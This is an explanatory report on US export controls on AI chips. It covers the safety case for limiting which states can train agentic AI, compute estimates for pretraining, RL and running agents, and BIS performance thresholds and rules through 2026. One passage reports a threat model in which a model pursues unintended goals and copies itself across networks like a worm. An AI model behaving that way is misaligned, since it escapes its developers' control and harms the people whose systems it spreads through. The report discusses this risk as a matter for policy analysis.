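# Chip export controls as a limit on which states can train agentic AI

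## The argument for using chip controls to limit who builds AI agents

Export controls require companies to get a government license before shipping certain goods to certain foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. China is the main target, but the rules cover every state in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. That list also includes Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

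US officials defend the controls on military and economic grounds. Some people who worry about AI safety support them because the controls might keep the most capable AI agents away from governments and companies that would build them with too little care.

### Why chips, and not data, code or people

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Many of these chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs). The chips at issue are used in data centers, where thousands are wired together to work as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Developers use them for training, which sets a model's internal numbers (its weights),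 and for inference, which means running the finished model. "Compute" means the computing power used for either.

An agentic AI system, or agent, is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools with little human direction. When a programmer reports a fault, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot suggests a change. This independence worries safety researchers. Sastry and colleagues list, among possible future dangers, a model that pursues goals nobody intended and copies itself through computer networks like a worm. They add that this could happen inside the company that built the model, before its release.

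Building a model takes compute, data, algorithms and talented people. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, compare how well a government could control each of these, and the trained model as well:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
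| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments, but the reasons behind them are concrete. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time of the ratings, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, which makes it easier to detect. However, a satellite image can reveal a data center without showing whether anyone inside is training an AI model, and an owner may build underground. A chip's holder can cut off other users, and capacity in use by one person is unavailable to others. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for free, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but they have no comparable way to measure talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what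 a government may do about where researchers work.

The US has leverage over AI chips because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, cost over $100 million each and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the US share of global AI compute capacity at 96 percent in late 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent. The US government has direct authority over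 the American designers. To control the rest of the supply chain, it relies on allied governments and on rules that cover foreign goods made with US technology.

Sastry and colleagues doubt that policing the use of finished models, without controlling chips, would be enough to prevent the worst risks. One copy of a model runs on little hardware, so the authorities would struggle to find every copy, and a thief who takes the weights can run them anywhere. Even a small deployment can also cause disproportionate harm. Training is easier to police because it is large, slow and visible.

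### What US officials want from the controls

According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the October 2022 controls aimed to cut Chinese AI and supercomputing off from high-end chips, stop Chinese firms from designing and making such chips, and stop them from building their own chipmaking equipment. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes the broader purpose as slowing China's chip industry and keeping the US lead in the computing that AI depends on.

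The newest official statement of this argument is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026. It extends licensing to foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of compute to companies from the listed states. The stated danger is that those companies will train and run advanced models for military and intelligence work, with examples including weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.) These are all things a hostile government would do on purpose, and the list does not include accidents with badly built agents.

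Officials also want customers for American technology. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commerce. Someone who mainly feared the spread of frontier AI would be unlikely to put it that way.

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to a safety policy. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it would have made the strongest US models, and the large chip clusters needed to train them, available to buyers and countries willing to accept certain safety and security conditions. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule repealed it.

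### The safety argument in four premises

People who make the safety argument compare chip controls to nuclear non-proliferation, the policy of keeping the means of making nuclear weapons from spreading. The comparison is loose. Sastry and colleagues, who develop it at length, concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and that a capable model has far more uses than enriched fuel.

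*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models of the day. The US rules instead deny chips to states on an arms-embargo list, and a state cannot get off that list by meeting a safety standard. The rules therefore shut out a careful Chinese laboratory and supply a careless American one, so the safety argument for them depends on such cases being the exception.

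*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also draws on nuclear policy, but it aims its non-proliferation measures at terrorists and other rogue actors. Rival powers would restrain each other by threatening mutual sabotage, and would cooperate to keep chips from everyone else. China would then be a partner in non-proliferation.

Applied to the controls that exist, the safety argument needs four premises:

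1. Training the most capable agents takes compute that only advanced chips can supply.
2. The United States can deny those chips to the states it chooses.
3. A state without the chips cannot get the capability another way.
4. The states denied chips are less careful than the states supplied, and the delay is worth its costs.

Premise 1 rests on scaling, the steady improvement of models as developers use more compute. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, according to Sastry and colleagues, mostly because developers bought more chips and not because chips got cheaper. Belfield writes that the premise would be undercut if scaling stopped producing better models, algorithms improved greatly, or developers learned to spread a training run over many sites. It would also weaken if developers could use a large enough number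 of less advanced chips instead, since the barrier would then be money and electricity. For agents in particular, the premise would weaken if a little extra training and better software tools could turn a mediocre model into a first-rate agent. Some dangerous systems, such as narrow models for biology, may never need frontier-scale compute.

The supply chain supports premise 2 on paper, but in practice buyers can smuggle chips through third countries or rent them in a foreign data center without importing anything. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide, such as checking who uses a chip after the sale and detecting diversion through another country. A few hundred smuggled chips would not refute the premise, but enough for a training run near the frontier would, whether they were in one place or linked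 together.

The safety argument also applies to actual policy only if the United States uses its power to deny chips. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to review sales to China case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the conditions for these sales in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Premise 3 covers everything a state might do without restricted chips. It could make its own chips or train with less compute. It could train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. It could also steal a model or download an open-weight one, whose weights the developer has published. Chip controls don't directly prevent any of this, which is why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists such controls as only one kind of non-proliferation, alongside stopping the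 spread of models that could automate AI research and securing research organizations' algorithms and data. But the US dropped its export control on model weights in the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The controls may even speed up the development of substitutes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who expect Chinese firms to design American parts out of their products, and others who think Chinese engineers are becoming more efficient because of scarcity. Sastry and colleagues accept some of this, but argue that a supply chain free of US involvement would be extremely hard to build and that the incentive to find efficient algorithms was already very strong before any restrictions. The strongest evidence against premise 3 would be a state that matched the best agents at about the same time, without restricted chips and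 without copying a leader. Matching them by copying would be weaker evidence, because copying only reproduces what someone else has already built.

Premise 4 combines a comparison with a value judgment. The comparison fails if developers in the denied states test and secure their models about as well as developers elsewhere, or if the developers with plenty of chips turn out to be the reckless ones. Whether it holds is an empirical question that an arms-embargo list does not settle. A fallback argument does not depend on the comparison. Sastry and colleagues note that international coordination on the responsible use of compute could become harder as more states hold large amounts of it. Someone who accepts that can favor fewer holders without thinking any of them especially careless.

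*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible side effects of the controls, including estranged allies, an antagonized China and a Chinese chip industry beyond the reach of any safety mechanism built into Western chips. The last of these would itself reduce safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that governments could rule out covert, dangerous AI development if they could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm what those chips were doing. A separate Chinese supply chain would make those chips much harder to account for.

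The value of the delay also depends on how the leaders use it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the policy's aim as slowing China and giving the United States more time to advance its own AI. That extra time improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to make its systems safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments that loosen AI rules to stay ahead take on permanent risks for a temporary lead.

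### Delay, and the number of agents

Hardly anyone expects the controls to keep a large, determined state from frontier AI forever. The American Action Forum, which regards them as a national-security tool, says policymakers should expect them to slow China, not stop it. It cites the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The committee delayed its adversaries but did not prevent them from getting the technology.

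A rough sum gives a sense of how long a delay might be. Suppose a denied state can gather only a tenth of the leader's training compute, and that both sides' compute doubles every six months, the historical pace that Sastry and colleagues report. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap:

lag = 6 months × log₂(10) ≈ 20 months

A state with a hundredth of the compute lags by about 40 months, and each further tenfold shortage adds only another 20. This estimate assumes equal skill and no copying, so it overstates the effect of the controls if the denied state can copy. It also assumes that the denied state's compute keeps growing. If it stopped growing, the lag would widen every year, although better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability.

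A 20-month delay may be enough if the danger is that a careless state gets the capability before anyone has prepared, but it does little more than postpone the danger if the problem is that such a state has the capability at all. Sastry and colleagues argue that society should use its most powerful controllable compute to build defenses, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, before the same abilities reach hardware that nobody can control.

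Controls that fail to stop a state from training a model may still limit how many agents it can run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, but serving thousands of users takes thousands. AI Frontiers judged in mid-2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might be limiting their use. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that year, it had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it lacked enough chips to run the model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that Washington should restrict chips suited to running models, such as Nvidia's H20, as well as those suited to training them.

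Limiting how many agents a state can run helps against some dangers and not others. A model that can help someone design a pathogen does its damage in a handful of runs, on hardware that no export rule could keep out of a country, but a campaign of thousands of hacking agents working around the clock needs many chips. Running and training also overlap more for agents than they did for earlier models. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well, so a shortage of chips for running agents is partly a shortage of chips for training them.

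## How much compute it takes to train and run an agentic model

Premise 1 is that only advanced chips can supply the compute behind the most capable agents. Whether that is true depends on how much compute these agents need, which changes over a model's life. A developer first pretrains the model on text, then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train it on tasks that require tools, and then runs it for users (inference).

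A chip's peak arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips can each limit how fast this work runs. Arithmetic speed is counted in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from the memory beside its processor. The links matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip.

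### Pretraining

In pretraining the model practices predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. For each token the chips make a forward pass through the network to compute the prediction, then a backward pass to compute how each weight should change. On the way forward each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes six operations per weight per token. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the resulting rule of thumb:

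training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which hold many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

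Take an illustrative model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it averages 35 percent of its peak, a figure known as its utilization, it does about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 75 days, and the run needs about 4,000 H100s. Chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 1,600 would be enough at the same utilization.

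The number of chips a training run needs depends heavily on utilization. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 15 percent, the illustrative run would need about 9,300 H100s.

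The example is close to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 32 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* applies the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and gets 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

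The table below gives Unemployment Labs' estimates for newer Chinese models, which assume that the developers trained on Blackwell chips for two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash).

| Model | Developer | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
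| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The ranges are wide, but even their upper ends are in the thousands of chips. Unemployment Labs prices the largest of these clusters at $150 million to $200 million, based on roughly $70,000 per chip.

Arithmetic speed is the main limit in pretraining, provided the links between chips keep up. The chips have to pool their corrections to the weights after every step, and in a mixture of experts they also have to send each token to the chips that hold the blocks that will process it. DeepSeek calculated that for V4-Pro, this second kind of traffic stops limiting speed once a chip has one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 × 10¹² FLOP per second of computing, if the software overlaps communication with calculation. A chip with the H100's speed would therefore need about 160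 gigabytes per second, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers that bandwidth beyond the threshold brings diminishing returns. The threshold covers one kind of layer in one design, so it may not apply to other models, but it helps explain how a developer can train on chips with slow links. Denain and Wu note that the H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has worse memory and interconnect bandwidth, and DeepSeek still trained V3 on it.

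### Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools

A pretrained model can continue a text but has had little training in completing tasks. In agentic RL, the developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, in a sandbox (an isolated computer where it can do no harm). The model writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats the cycle, perhaps for tens of thousands of tokens. An automatic check then scores the attempt.

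In agentic RL, the model generates its own training examples, each a long run of the model, whereas pretraining uses existing text. Much of the compute therefore goes to inference, which relies more heavily on a different part of the chip than pretraining does.

In pretraining the chip processes whole passages at once, so each weight it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens. In inference the model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token the chip has to fetch all the active weights, and it does only two operations with each. If the illustrative model stores each of its 50 billion active parameters in one byte and runs on a device with the H100's speed and memory bandwidth, roughly 3 terabytes per second, fetching the weights takes about 17 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the chip served only one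 session this way, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators get around this by batching, which means running many sessions side by side so that they share each fetch of the weights. But each session needs its own key-value (KV) cache, a store of intermediate results for everything the model has read and written so far. The chip has to read this cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the length of the run. Agents run long, so their caches are big and fewer sessions fit on a chip. That is why DeepSeek put so much effort into shrinking the cache. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

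Memory has become more of a bottleneck as hardware has improved. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center chips, in the 16-bit format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 11-fold in five years and memory bandwidth grows slightly less than 3-fold.

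Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilization for RL than for pretraining. Their main text gives 5 to 20 percent, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent, so the estimate is uncertain. A rough calculation gives a figure within the main text's range. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the chips run at 5 percent of peak while generating and 35 percent while learning, generation takes about 70 percent of the total time, even though it is only a quarter of the arithmetic. Average utilization is then 14 percent.

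RL's share of training compute depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or in chips. Suppose the developer of the illustrative model uses a tenth as many FLOP for RL as for pretraining, enough for about 22 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. At 10 percent utilization, RL would occupy about 1,400 H100s for 75 days, over a third of the number that pretraining needed. At 2 percent, it would occupy nearly 7,000.

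Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. RL was still a small fraction of total training cost when OpenAI built o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote that major gains in capability were coming from larger RL runs and that the labs were "laser focused" on scaling them further.

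The highest figure is for Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that it spent more compute on RL than on pretraining the base model. Digital Applied is a marketing blog, and RL's share could be high because the base model was small and took little compute to pretrain. The figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the largest models.

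Experiments that divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL can show which split works best, but so far they have been done only at toy scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that for a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. For the larger models, extra RL did little to raise the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries, and sometimes lowered it slightly, so more pretraining could be a better use of compute. The largest model had 680 million parameters, about a seventieth of what V4-Pro activates for each token, so these results are weak evidence for or against giving RL a larger share at the frontier.

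DeepSeek's report describes training V4's skills in several steps, each of which involved generating text. The company first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other fields, and for different amounts of reasoning, each with its own RL stage. It then merged more than ten of them into a single model by having that model write its own answers and training it to match the specialists' predictions for each next token.

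Engineers are also reducing wasted computation. Training examples in agentic RL repeat much of the same text because several attempts often share a beginning. *psRL* (2026) presents software that processes the shared text once, raising training throughput by up to 5.2 times.

### Running many agents at once

A state that has trained a model still needs chips to run it, because each agent occupies part of a chip while it is working.

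Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If the two figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average, day and night.

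The illustrative model gives a lower estimate of the hardware for such a workforce. Each token takes 10¹¹ FLOP to generate, so an agent writing 50 tokens per second uses 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second. An H100 at 5 percent utilization supplies ten times that, so one chip serves ten agents, and 30,000 agents need about 3,000 chips. This estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, which would raise the number of chips, and the pauses while their tools run, which would lower it. A model with five times as many active parameters would need five times as many chips.

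An estimate based on prices is far higher. In an Anthropic demonstration published in April 2026, nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22 per agent per hour. Denain and Wu put the rental price of an H800 at $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, so $22 would rent around ten chips for each agent, a hundred times the estimate above. Some of the difference may come from a larger model or a higher price per chip, but much more probably comes from the experiments, since an agent that does AI research has to train and test models of its own. If all 30,000 agents cost this much, the bill would be about $1.5 billion per quarter. Anthropic could afford that, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of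 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Few governments or companies in the states under US controls could buy the equivalent, even if the chips were on sale.

RL makes inference more important, because much of its benefit comes from models that make good use of longer outputs. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure this from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20 percent to around 80, while 100 times more RL training raised it only from around 33 to around 66. Ord concluded that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more RL training. Epoch AI considers the data insufficient for that estimate, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and RL methods have improved since. But it agrees that harder tasks take more steps, and that the user pays for them each time.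 A developer that catches up with a rival in training can therefore still lack the chips to let its agents think for as long as the rival's.

Falling prices weaken this limit. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability drops 5 to 10 times per year, though it warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. At that rate, a state with few chips could run last year's agents in large numbers while rationing the newest. Countries with plenty of chips face rationing too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

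### Which parts need a frontier-scale cluster

Pretraining a strong base model most clearly needs thousands of advanced chips, linked together in one place or nearly so. But 4,000 H100s is a modest cluster by current standards. Scaling down from Sastry and colleagues' figure for 20,000 H100s, it would draw about 5 megawatts before cooling, which makes it harder to spot from the air. At Denain and Wu's rental prices, using the cluster for 75 days would cost $11 million to $22 million. That cost stops most organizations, but not a determined state that can get the chips.

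The final run, however, accounts for less than half of a developer's compute spending. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If the illustrative run were a tenth of its developer's spending, the whole program would cost $110 million to $220 million, about what MiniMax ($141 million) and Z.ai ($216 million) each spent over a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024.

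Followers might avoid some of the experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If followers can skip the experiments, controls that leave them enough chips for a final run limit them less than the tenfold gap suggests.

RL puts looser demands on the cluster because separate attempts at a task do not depend on one another. The chips that generate these attempts need good memory more than fast links to distant machines. DeepSeek built its generation service so that the company's other jobs can interrupt it, and it resumes from a saved record of the tokens already written. This work suits chips scattered over several sites, or older chips left over from other uses. Only the step that updates the weights needs a tightly linked group of chips.

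Training a small agent takes very little compute. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes an RL run on a model with 8 billion parameters that took about 72 hours on four H200s, or 288 chip-hours. The illustrative pretraining run takes 7.2 million chip-hours, 25,000 times as many. The 288 chip-hours leave out the compute someone else used to pretrain the model, and the extra runs needed to test each variation. Still, no export control on chips could prevent training at this scale, and anyone who can obtain a good pretrained model can turn it into some kind of agent.

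The hard part of premise 1 is judging how good an agent a modest training run can produce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a compact model from September, gives the model's pass rate on Deep-SWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, as 74.2 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0 percent, and DeepSeek's previous version, V4-Flash, 54.4 percent. These are DeepSeek's own figures on one benchmark, and developers can tune a model to a benchmark without making it as good at other tasks.

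DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly four times as much compute to pretrain as V4-Flash, a smaller model of the same generation. V4-Flash matched V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks but trailed it on harder tasks. The gap in factual knowledge was much wider. On a test of short factual questions, the pretrained V4-Flash got 30 percent right and the pretrained V4-Pro got 55 percent. An agent can look up some of the facts it doesn't know, but it can't so easily look up what a harder task requires, and the extra pretraining compute still gave V4-Pro an advantage on those tasks.

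## What the US rules restrict and what has been licensed for sale

BIS restricts chip exports by setting numerical limits, under entry 3A090 of its control list, rather than by listing banned products. Sellers work out whether their chips exceed the limits. Twice since 2022, Nvidia has redesigned a chip to fit under them, and each time the US government then moved to block it. In January 2026, BIS instead set limits high enough for a chip that Nvidia was already selling in the United States.

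### How BIS measures a chip

The main limit is on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count this as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips can usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score either way. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts. BIS ignores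 the doubled speeds that datasheets often advertise for data in which half the numbers are zeros.

At 16 bits, an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, peaks at 148 trillion FLOP, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulates.

H100: 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia builds both on the same processor and holds back the H20's speed.

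BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the figure by adding older silicon. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 19.5. Without a density limit, a seller could split a fast chip into smaller ones for the buyer to link together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.5 and it would still need a license. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,584, would not need one, but a buyer would have to link ten times as many chips and would lose much of the speed to communication between them.

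For chips that companies design or market for data centers, the limits work out as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A license |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A license |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | A license, or an exception that involves notifying BIS first |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | A license, or an exception that involves notifying BIS first |
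| Anything lower | Anything lower | Nothing under these limits |

The limits do not cover other chips, such as gaming graphics cards, if their TPP is under 4,800, and exporters can use exceptions for some of the faster ones. A separate limit covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which mainly affects Chinese chipmakers. Memory that sits beside a processor does not count under that limit or raise the chip's TPP.

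BIS normally applies a presumption of denial to license applications for chip exports to arms-embargoed states, which means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. The presumption also applies to buyers headquartered in those states, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces it too. Exports to some other states also need licenses, but Washington has been more lenient with them. In July 2026 it eased exports of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

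### Two chips built to fit under the limits

The first limits, in October 2022, were simpler. A chip needed a license only if it met two conditions at once: a TPP of 4,800 or more, and links that could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips. Those figures sit at or just below the specifications of the A100, which was Nvidia's leading data-center chip before the H100. (The A100's TPP is 4,992 and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.)

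A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering one of them. It sold China the A800 and the H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from slower links and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training hardly uses it. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, against the H100's 900. That is 200 in each direction for the H800, still above the roughly 160 that DeepSeek's calculation implies for the heaviest extra traffic in V4-Pro. This comparison covers only part of the problem, because links between servers are slower for every chip. Even so, a developer willing to design around the slower links, as DeepSeek did with V3, lost little.

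A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition and replaced the old criteria with the TPP and density limits, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses because their arithmetic speed was unchanged.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed to fall just within the limits. The chip's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. If the chip were 2 percent faster, Nvidia would have needed a license or an exception.

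The October 2023 limits did not restrict links or memory, so Nvidia could keep both fast in the H20. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's, and its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. The illustrative pretraining run from the previous section would still take about 27,000 H20s instead of 4,000 H100s. But generating text depends more on memory, and the H20 would fetch the same model's weights in 12.5 milliseconds, compared with about 15 for the H100. The limits therefore slowed the training of a base model far more than they slowed the agents built on it.

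The government closed this gap without changing the published limits. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that officials had told it to get a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licenses, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

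### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200, which uses the H100's processor with more and faster memory, far exceeded the previous limits on sales to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. For exports to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, is closer to both limits and explains where they were set. Blackwell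 chips, with a TPP of about 40,000 or more, remain under a presumption of denial. So do the H200 and MI325X if the buyer is in Russia, Iran or another embargoed state. Of these states, China got the easiest treatment, though it has the best chance of training frontier agents.

The rule also ends the cycle in which chipmakers design new chips to fit the limits. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States on the day the rule was published, and the applicant has to explain any change to its specifications since launch. A new chip made for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, would not qualify.

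The applicant has to certify several other things:

- US customers' orders will not be delayed, and chip factories will not shift capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50 percent of the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited users can't reach the chips over a network.
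- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test the chips there before export, although it may test a sample from each batch.

The exporter must also list any remote users in China and seven other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there.

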